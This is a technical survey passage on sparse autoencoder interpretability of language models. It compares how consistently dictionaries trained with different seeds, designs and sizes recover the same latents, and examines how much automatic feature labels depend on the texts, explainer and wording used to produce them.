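In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent also represents the general feature on those inputs. Suppose dictionary A has one latent for all plural nouns and another for irregular forms, with directions at right angles. On "mice", the plural latent fires with strength 3 and the irregular latent with strength 4. Dictionary B has a plural latent with the same direction as A's, but it doesn't fire on irregular plurals. Instead, one absorbing latent fires on "mice" with strength 5, and its direction is 0.6 of the plural direction plus 0.8 of the irregular one. Since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4, both dictionaries produce the same reconstruction.

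The L1 penalty pushes training towards B because, as in the toy example of the activation (3, 4), it is lower for one latent with strength 5 than for two with a total of 7. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Those rates are measured against directions from classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they show how far latents depart from human categories, not necessarily from the model's own.

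Suppose again that 36 per cent of the plural latent's energy comes from irregular plurals, and that the strengths there always stand in the ratio 3 to 4. If A's plural latent has an energy of 1, its irregular latent has 0.64. B's plural latent has 0.64 and its absorbing latent has 1. With the firing costs and no penalty, the cheapest plan is:

| From A | To B's plural latent | To B's absorbing latent |
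|---|---|---|
| Plural latent (energy 1) | 0.64, at cost 0.4 | 0.36, at cost 0.8 |
| Irregular latent (energy 0.64) | 0 | 0.64, at cost 0 |

Dividing the cost by the total energy of 1.64 gives about 0.33. The 0.36 in the upper right equals the absorbed share. A one-to-one rule would pair plural with plural at 0.8 and irregular with absorbing at 1, which looks like an excellent match but hides the absorption. Comparing by direction would match the two plural latents perfectly and not show the gap in B's at all.

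Someone who switches off B's plural latent to see what the model does without plurals would leave the plural signal on "mice" in place. A translation can repair this here, because the strength of A's plural latent always equals the strength of B's plus 0.6 times that of the absorbing latent. This works only because the strengths of the two signals that the absorbing latent carries stay in a fixed ratio. One latent could not carry both if they varied independently.

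Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the plan has this clear meaning only when these few latents are considered alone and the penalty is close to zero. In a whole dictionary, every other latent is also part of the plan. The meaning also depends on how latents are compared. They construct a case in which the plural direction raises an output and the irregular direction lowers it, while the absorbing latent raises it overall. When latents are compared by the similarity of their effects, the optimal plan sends as much of the irregular latent's energy as possible to B's plural latent, so the amounts transferred no longer show what was absorbed.

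### What the measures find in trained dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues tried these methods on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for simple stories. They trained five SAEs of 64 latents each, with 16 active at a time, on the same data in the same order. The table gives averages over the ten pairs of SAEs, measured on stories about animals.

| Similarity | Nearest neighbour, average | One-to-one, average | Latents with a neighbour at 0.7 or above |
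|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1% |
| Firing | 0.63 | 0.57 | 31% |

The choice of measure matters much more here than the choice between the two rules, but some of the difference between the rows is an artefact of chance overlap. Each latent fires on a quarter of tokens on average, and two unrelated latents that fire that often at constant strength would have a firing similarity of 0.25 by chance. Using Pearson correlation, which subtracts each latent's average first, lowers the one-to-one figure for firing from 0.57 to 0.48.

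A yes-or-no verdict on whether two latents match can mislead. Latent 21 of one SAE and latent 13 of another both fire most strongly on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, the transport plan sends 98.75 per cent of latent 21's energy to latent 13. This makes up only 54.76 per cent of latent 13's energy, because latent 13 has a share of its dictionary's energy about 1.8 times as large as latent 21's share of its own. Translating 21 as 13 is therefore nearly right, but translating 13 as 21 leaves out almost half of 13's energy. Suvorikova and colleagues add that even a high fraction does not establish that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect.

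The result also depends on which texts are used. With ε at 0.30, the average transport cost was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about family. The difference is small but consistent. After fifteen more SAEs were added, all 190 pairs agreed less on the family stories. About 64 per cent of the difference came from shifts in how much energy each latent had, and the rest from changes in which latents fired together. With equal weights for all latents, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Measures of direction cannot detect the difference because they do not use the texts.

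The costs reflect the penalty as well as disagreement between the SAEs. At the same ε, comparing an SAE with itself gave a cost of about 0.38 instead of 0, because the penalty spreads energy to the wrong partners. Without the penalty, the costs between different SAEs fell to about 0.69 and 0.71, but the difference between the topics remained.

Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on three larger models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. With ten seeds at the smaller size, they could not establish an overall difference between the topics in any of the three. But for each model and dictionary size, they also tested 120 fractions like those for latents 21 and 13, and between 55 and 73 of them differed significantly between the two topics. Individual matches can therefore change with the subject of the text even when the average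 shows no clear difference.

Energy is also distributed very unevenly. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked and grouped the latents of these larger models' SAEs by their energy on neutral stories. At most 16 latents out of thousands were needed to reach half of the total energy, and they often fired on punctuation and common function words. These latents accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent of the transport cost, while the weakest group, with about 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent.

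In two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues also found that the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for those that fired least often to 0.96 for those that fired most often. This is a problem for users, who are more likely to need a rare latent, such as one for deception, than a frequent one, such as one for commas.

The penalty may exaggerate the disagreement among weak latents, because it pulls energy towards partners in proportion to the partners' own energy, and a weak latent's true counterpart is usually weak too. Suvorikova and colleagues calculated the groups' shares with ε at 0.10. At that setting, a Pythia SAE compared with itself sent only 28 to 29 per cent of its energy to the identical latents. The figure was 73 to 81 per cent for GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M, so the result is more reliable for those models. The team gives no confidence intervals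 for the shares, but in every SAE they trained for this comparison, the weak latents had more than their proportional share of the cost.

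## How much do dictionaries made for the same model agree?

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seeds can learn quite different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data and counted shared latents using their strict rule, which requires a match at 0.7 on both encoder and decoder directions. The two SAEs shared 30 per cent of their latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per dictionary, and 42 per cent for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents per dictionary.

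### Changing only the seed

In the Pythia comparison, a latent usually had either a close counterpart or a poor one, as measured by cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose call latents with poor counterparts orphans. They then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no close counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell as seeds were added, but by less each time, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If the trend continues, new SAEs will still have latents that none of the earlier ones had.

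Many orphans are interpretable. One had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. Its decoder cosine with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, and the partner's label was about characters inside longer words. Orphans scored lower on average than shared latents, but many still scored well, so a single run must miss some interpretable features that another run finds.

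Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs with more active latents per token, and higher after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier teams had reported that over 90 per cent of latents reappeared in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries with ReLU activations.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between dictionaries to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change improves. The random seed affects which one training reaches. They had not expected so little overlap between these solutions. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

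### Why another team found high agreement

Song and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading. They trained seven SAE designs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. TopK had the highest agreement between runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between latents matched one-to-one. TopK again scored highest on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at 0.79 with 65,536 latents.

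An average of 0.82 does not necessarily show more agreement than an overlap of 42 per cent, because the two numbers measure different things. Suppose 40 per cent of latents had perfect partners and the other 60 per cent had partners with a similarity just below 0.7. The average would be about 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, but only 40 per cent of latents would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter still, because it also requires the encoder directions to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures for each pair of SAEs: the average cosine with the nearest neighbour, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass the strict rule.

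The measure does not explain the whole gap. Song and colleagues published counts of their Pythia pairs by cosine range, and these imply that at least half of the pairs had decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.7. Their SAEs therefore probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's, but finding out how much more would require applying the same rule to both.

Tuning is a likely reason. For each design, Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest agreement. For TopK on Pythia this was K = 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that agreement falls as K rises. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much steeper fall. After a billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of latents were stable at K = 64 and 56 per cent at K = 128, but almost none at K = 256.

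Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionary was also half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and it was made for the residual stream instead of an MLP. Size can't be the main reason the results differ, because the Gemma dictionary was twice as large as Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionary and still averaged 0.79. Training length should have had the opposite effect, since Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens on Pythia.

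The studies also differ on which design is most consistent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared designs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. In that paper, a latent counts as stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with that of the original. BatchTopK, in the table, fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number on each token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

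| Design | Average cosine, Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Average cosine, Gemma 2 2B (Song and colleagues) | Stable latents, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Explained variance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% | 0.892 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% | 0.892 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% | 0.884 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.833 |

The GPT-2 figures are for SAEs with about 60 active latents per token. TopK SAEs agree most in both of Song and colleagues' columns, but ReLU SAEs agree most on GPT-2, as they did in Paulo and Belrose's results.

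Dead latents, which rarely or never fire, probably explain part of the reversal. Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs for Pythia had many of them. A dead latent's direction has little to do with the data, so it is unlikely to match anything in another run, and it lowers the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training term that makes dead latents fire again. JumpReLU's rise from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, in the same team's work, also suggests that agreement depends on more than the SAE's design.

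ReLU SAEs led in agreement on GPT-2, but they reconstructed less of the activations. TopK SAEs show a similar trade-off. When Gerasimov and colleagues lowered K from 80 to 32, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent, but explained variance also fell, from 0.902 to 0.862. So high agreement is possible, as Song and colleagues argue, but a team can also get it by making dictionaries that capture less of the activations.

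### Latents that reappear and latents that don't

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, all with K = 64 and the same billion tokens in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and gave each of its latents a reappearance rate:

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match at 0.7 or above / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, but about a tenth of the dictionary's latents reappeared in 5 per cent of runs or fewer, and the team calls these unstable. Pairing latents one to one instead of by nearest neighbour gave almost the same matches.

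To find out how much each kind of latent matters, the researchers removed random sets of stable and unstable latents from the reconstructions in separate tests. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones). Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing stable ones lowered it substantially. The results were similar when the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

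These are averages over ordinary text. A latent that fires on two tokens in a thousand can have little effect on the average loss but a large one on the few passages where it fires. The test shows that a typical unstable latent contributes little to general prediction, but some could still matter to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to describe different things. Labels for unstable latents typically described fragments of words, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable latents had labels such as "reflexive pronouns and words referring to oneself or others". Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, 38.9 per cent of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 per cent for stable ones. Using only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 88 out of 100 latents correctly into the two kinds, without being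 told what the kinds were.

As the researchers raised the training data from ten million to ten billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then settled at about 8 per cent. The share also varied a good deal between models and layers. It never rose above about 4 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, but it reached 22 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6 per cent with 16,384 latents to 47 per cent with 65,536. But at layer 4 of GPT-2, larger dictionaries had fewer unstable latents, so Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less does not hold everywhere.

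Reappearance does seem to depend on something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, very few latents were stable, although automatic labels could still get high detection scores. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

Researchers may be able to identify unstable latents without training dozens of SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six statistics from a single run to predict which latents are stable. Its predictions scored 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

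### Finding a plane without finding its latents

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that an unstable latent is often one of several ways to describe something real, rather than noise. They took all the unstable latents of one SAE and found the subspace that their decoder directions span, meaning all the vectors those directions can combine to make. The main directions of that subspace also accounted well for the unstable latents of the other SAEs. A classifier trained to pick out unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

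An artificial dataset shows how this can happen. The researchers made 100 feature vectors in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight of these vectors. TopK SAEs trained on the activations found the eighty general features almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

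The reason is easiest to see with three arrows of length 1 in a plane, pointing at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The arrows at 0 and 120 degrees add up to exactly the arrow at 60 degrees:

(1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)

An activation that contains the two outer features is therefore identical to one that contains only the middle feature. Twenty features in the plane produce many such coincidences, at least approximately. One SAE may place its latents near some of the true features, while another uses directions in between, and both rebuild the activations about equally well. Every run has to recover the plane, because an SAE that left it out would lose everything the twenty features contribute, but the latents' positions within the plane are much less constrained. Similarly, different SAEs divide the weekday circle in different places.

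Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the individual features from the artificial data. They selected activations on which only one unstable latent fired and added the SAE's reconstruction error to that latent's contribution. The corrected vectors clustered around the true features, and the researchers used the cluster centres as new directions. But they had to know in advance how many features lay in the plane, and they present the method as a diagnostic, not a way to train SAEs.

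The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example of the plane may suggest. The unstable latents effectively used about 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 500, by the team's measure, compared with about 81 per cent for stable ones. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance. The classifier is better evidence that the region is distinctive, though its F1 score was only about 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way that instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises this way.

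If unstable latents were noise, there would be nothing to translate. But if they are different directions in a shared plane, a latent in one dictionary has no single counterpart in the other, though a combination of the other's latents can rebuild its direction. A translator would then have to work with groups of latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the reappearance rates to make a more stable dictionary. They pooled latents from several runs, dropped near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the new dictionary. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. During this training, however, some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

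### When do the data allow only one dictionary?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adapts the idea to SAEs. Its definition requires that any two runs on unlimited data end with nearly the same decoder directions and nearly the same latent strengths on every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. It doesn't require the latents to be the model's true features. But if two runs give different results, at least one has failed to find the true features.

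Song and colleagues rely on an older result about sparse dictionaries, which uses the spark condition. A dictionary meets this condition at sparsity k if no two different lists of strengths with at most k active latents each rebuild the same activation. The earlier toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meets it for k = 1 because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails for k = 2 because it can rebuild (3, 4) from either the first two directions or the last one alone. Twenty directions in a plane also fail for k = 2, for the same reason.

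The condition holds if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, so that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. According to the theorem, if two dictionaries meet the condition and both exactly rebuild a rich enough set of activations, using at most k active latents for each, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. This is true even when a dictionary has many more latents than an activation has numbers.

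Song and colleagues proved that a TopK SAE meets the spark condition if its encoder can undo its decoder. This means that when the decoder builds an activation from any list of strengths with at most k active latents, the encoder returns that same list. Two different lists therefore can't produce the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both.

The theorem makes high agreement possible in principle, but its conditions are a long way from real training. SAEs do not rebuild activations exactly, and the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 left about a tenth of the variance unexplained. The theorem's example of a rich enough set is also enormous. For m latents it contains

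k × (number of ways to choose k latents from m)²

activations. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, as in Song and colleagues' best Pythia SAE, that is more than 10¹³⁰, while they trained on 500 million. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it. Song and colleagues accept that they can't verify this condition on a language model, and treat their measured agreement as evidence of consistency and not as a consequence of the theorem.

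Nelson and colleagues proved a version that tolerates some error. It replaces the spark condition with one that limits how far the decoder can stretch or shrink a list of strengths z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Latents at right angles have a δ of 0, and two latents with a cosine of 0.6 have a δ of 0.6. In the second case, the list of strengths (1, 1) has a squared length of 2 but rebuilds a vector with a squared length of 3.2, while (1, −1) rebuilds one with a squared length of 0.8. Lists with negative numbers matter even for SAEs whose strengths are never negative, because the difference between two lists can contain them. If δ is small, two clearly different lists can't rebuild nearly the same activation.

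Nobody could check this for every combination of latents in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the combinations that occur, taking the latents active on any two inputs together. They add three further conditions:

- The reconstruction error must be low on almost every input.
- Latents must occur in varied company, so that no two of them always fire together.
- For each set of latents that fires together, the strengths must vary independently enough to cover a range of combinations.

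If all these conditions hold, two runs must agree approximately, and the difference between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The second condition excludes the earlier example in which every activation is a multiple of g₁ + g₂. The two vectors never appear separately in that data, so no method could determine how to separate them.

### The same directions, different active latents

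Even if two SAEs learn exactly the same dictionary, they may describe the same activation with different latents. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs activations within the same error but activates different latents on some inputs.

They measured this on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and K = 40. After one-to-one matching, the decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.813, almost the same as Song and colleagues' figure. To compare which latents fired on each input, they divided the number active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.398. If each SAE has 40 active latents, about 23 of them correspond, so someone who used the two dictionaries to explain one token would get lists that differ in nearly half of their entries.

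Suvorikova and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their tiny SAEs, where far more latents matched by firing than by direction. The two results are compatible because Nelson and colleagues paired latents by direction and then compared when they fired, while Suvorikova and colleagues looked for each latent's best partner separately on each measure.

Nelson and colleagues tried three changes that their theory suggested. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap of active latents on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.631, and the average cosine to 0.873. Adding a penalty to keep δ small then lowered the overlap to 0.526. Replacing the encoder with one that works in several steps gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to 0.375, below that of the original TopK SAE. On artificial data that fit the theory's assumptions, made from 4,096 random directions, the three changes together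 raised the overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle for the multi-step version on Pythia is that training fails to find the best solution.

### Changing the size, the design or the site

The rates so far compare SAEs of the same size and design. Gerasimov and colleagues report that 81 per cent of ReLU latents are stable, meaning that other ReLU runs also contain them. A TopK dictionary for the same layer might not contain them.

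Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for a small transformer with 25 million parameters that writes chemical structures as strings of characters. They trained ReLU SAEs with 2,048 and 8,192 latents on the same layers and matched each latent to the most similar direction in the other dictionary. The average cosine similarity was above 0.92 in early layers. Fewer latents had a good match in deeper layers, and the researchers compare this to broad concepts splitting into narrower ones.

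This is encouraging, but finding a close match among 8,192 latents is easier than matching two dictionaries one to one. Chemical notation also has far fewer kinds of symbol than ordinary language, so there may be only a few sensible ways to divide the activations, at least in the early layers, which mostly recognise atoms and bonds. The result may therefore not carry over to a model like Llama.

Changing the training goal can affect agreement more than changing the seed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared ordinary SAEs with two alternatives on GPT-2 small. All three types started with 46,080 latents, used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and were applied to the residual stream at layer 6. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's next-token predictions when its output replaces the activation,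 rather than to reconstruct the activation itself. The other alternative is also trained to keep activations in later layers close to their original values.

Two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds had similar directions, and so did two SAEs of the third version, but two purely end-to-end SAEs had quite different ones. Evidently, many sets of directions can lead to the same output through different intermediate steps. So training a dictionary to reproduce the model's output doesn't by itself make the dictionary more reproducible.

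Braun and colleagues also compared the designs with one another, using SAEs that damaged the model's predictions by about the same amount. On average, end-to-end latents were not very similar to their nearest neighbours in the ordinary SAE, and some had nothing close to a match. Latents of the third version were much more similar to ordinary ones, but they too included a separate group with poor matches. The ordinary SAE also used about 69 active latents per token, compared with 28 and 37 for the others. In this experiment, dictionaries with nearly equal effects on prediction differed both in their directions and in how many latents they used to represent an activation.

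Latents from different sites in a model usually have to be compared by when they fire or what effects they have. Between neighbouring layers of the residual stream, their decoder directions can also be compared to some extent, because each layer adds to the same list of numbers. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for latents in one layer of GPT-2 whose decoder direction reappeared in the next layer at a cosine of 0.7. Stable latents were much more likely to have such a match than unstable ones.

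A shared random seed can make dictionaries for different layers seem to agree more than they do. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 with good results, using Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on the shared seed.

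Dictionaries from different teams usually differ in several of these ways at once, as EleutherAI's and Llama Scope's do for layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. When SAEs were trained on the same MLP in the closely related Llama 3 8B with only the seed changed, 70 per cent of latents had no counterpart. Those SAEs were about the same size as Llama Scope's larger ones. So if one team's dictionary has a latent for deception and the other's has nothing like it, that is weak evidence that the teams disagree about the model.

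## How far does a label depend on the way it was produced?

Two dictionaries for one model can differ because they contain different latents, or seem to differ because their makers labelled them differently. Researchers can measure the effect of labelling by keeping one latent or neuron fixed and changing only the evidence, the explainer or the texts used to label it.

### What makes a unit fire and what it adds

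Most automatic labels describe the texts that activate a unit. A label can instead describe what the unit makes the model more likely to output, and the two descriptions may have nothing in common.

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Transluce's method automatically generated a description of this neuron that covers only when it activates. Shone and Dunlap point out that the description does not mention John.

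This neuron's output is also easy to get backwards. A neuron has little effect unless its gate is open, meaning that its gate value, g · x, is clearly positive. When this neuron's gate is open, its up value, u · x, is negative, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of −w rather than of its fixed vector w. A label based on w alone would describe the opposite of what the neuron contributes.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) compares labels based on the texts that activate a feature with labels based on the feature's effect on the model's output. When the researchers strengthened features while the model wrote text, labels based on activating texts often failed to capture the effect. They made output-based labels from either the tokens that became more likely when they strengthened the feature or the tokens that the feature's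 direction favours when the model's last step is applied to it directly. These labels described a feature's effect better, but labels that combined both kinds of evidence best described both what activates a feature and what it does. The output-based labels also helped the researchers find texts that activate some features that had seemed dead.

Output evidence is probably most useful late in the model. Layer 28 is near the end of Llama's 32 layers, so what a neuron adds there influences the next word fairly directly. A neuron in an early layer affects the output only through many later steps, and the words it promotes may be a poor guide to its role. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description and J-lens readings of what it adds.

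Two labels for the same unit can therefore both be correct even if they share no words. If one dictionary's labels describe inputs and another's describe outputs, a reader could easily mistake matching features for different ones.

### Changing one step at a time

Even labels based on the same kind of evidence can disagree. Neuronpedia has two labels for latent 89524 in Arditi's dictionary for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label "the" from the strongest activations, while o4-mini used tokens paired with their activation strengths and wrote a label about key terms of Christian doctrine, such as "Scripture" and "Christ". The labels could both be partly right if the latent fires on "the" mainly in religious passages, but a reader couldn't guess one from the other. For latent 129409 in the same dictionary, the same two methods and models produced labels that agree,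 both listing the name "John".

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much each step of the labelling process affects the scores. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 100 to 270 latents in each comparison. Gemini Flash was the usual explainer and always the judge. The researchers varied five things:

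- **The corpus:** the Pile, which was also the SAEs' training text, the web collection C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- **The draw:** five random selections of ten texts from the 100 on which the latent fires most strongly.
- **The explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **The wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.
- **The SAE design:** BatchTopK, ReLU with an L1 penalty, or Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

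They used four scores: detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity. Purity measures whether the texts on which a latent fires most strongly are the ones that express the labelled concept. The table gives the percentage of variance due to each choice, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
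| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The choice of texts matters much more than the choice of explainer, at least for two explainers of similar ability. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the design usually matters least. The percentages are approximate, and a few differ somewhat from the figures in the paper's main text. Each column adds up to about 100, so the shares measure the five choices relative to one another and leave out differences between the latents themselves.

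The table has no row for the judge because van der Ben and colleagues used the same one throughout. In summarizing earlier work, they write that smaller judge models give lower detection and fuzzing scores. They also tested a limit of ten words per label but did not estimate its share of the variance. The limit lowered simulation scores on Apertus with both explainers but made little difference on Pythia.

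### The same label with different scores

A change in the average score matters less than a change in which latents score well. To measure the second, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within each latent)

If every latent keeps its score when the condition changes, the ICC is 1. If the ICC is near 0, a latent's score under one condition is almost no help in predicting its score under another.

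Detection scores were stable when only the wording changed, with an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, and fairly stable with a different explainer, at 0.75 and 0.85. The ICC fell to 0.15 and 0.41 across corpora, and to 0.18 and 0.07 across draws. Some latents may be specific to one kind of text, but scores were still unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. For simulation, the ICC across draws was slightly below zero, and the ten latents with the best scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as random picks would.

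Small tests explain part of this. The detection test used ten texts on which the latent fired and ten on which it did not, so one verdict by the judge moved the score by 0.05. The standard deviation between latents within one draw was also only about 0.05, so the test can't rank latents reliably. Paulo and colleagues used 200 snippets per latent. One verdict moved their scores by only 0.005, so their rankings may be steadier. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing, which may be why rewording a label changed them so much.

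A score can change while the label stays the same, as happened with latent 2208 of the Pythia SAE. In three of the five draws, the explainer wrote "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those three draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 each time.

The opposite also happens. Latent 63699 of the Apertus SAE got four different labels from the four corpora:

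| Corpus | Subject of the label | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles and introductions | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| C4 | Physical properties and processes | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements or beliefs | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GitHub | Assembly language code | 0.82 | 0.65 |

A reader who saw these labels in four dictionaries would probably assume they described four features. The simulation scores give no reason to prefer one label to another. The detection scores suggest that none is very good, since a judge using the labels could barely tell which texts the latent fires on.

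Labels produced from different corpora can sometimes fit under one broader concept. For latent 7223 of the Pythia SAE, the labels from the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia were about bacteria and disease, while the label from GitHub was about computer viruses. The paper suggests that the latent captures a general idea of viruses or infection, a label the explainer did not produce from any single corpus.

According to van der Ben and colleagues, labels stay similar even when their scores change. They used a language model to convert each label into a vector and found that labels from different corpora had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus. But this measure seems to give high values even to unrelated labels. Another Apertus latent had labels about titles, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code. Their similarity was 0.81, though van der Ben and colleagues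 acknowledge that they share no obvious concept. Labels may therefore vary between corpora more than the averages suggest.

### Labels that are simply wrong

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found many bad labels while testing a different kind of explainer in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe a Llama Scope latent from its direction, without seeing any texts, and used Neuronpedia's existing labels as the correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the new descriptions with the existing labels for 1,550 latents not used in training.

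The researchers examined 100 of the new descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had scored 0. About 28 per cent were plain mistakes by the new explainer. Another 43.5 per cent scored 0 because the original label was vague or wrong. In 18 per cent, the latent fires on fewer than one token in 100,000, which leaves very few examples to learn from. The remaining 11 per cent were acceptable descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly rejected.

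One of the mislabelled latents fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labelled it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The new explainer's label was "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". Anyone who reads the passages can see that the new label is better, whatever they think a feature is.

The 43.5 per cent comes from a sample containing only cases where the two descriptions appeared to have nothing in common, so it is not an error rate for Neuronpedia's labels. A fairer comparison uses all the held-out latents. Li and colleagues had a model predict each latent's strengths from a description and compared the predictions with the real values. The explainer's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 for the original labels it had learned from, presumably because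 random errors in labels are hard to learn.

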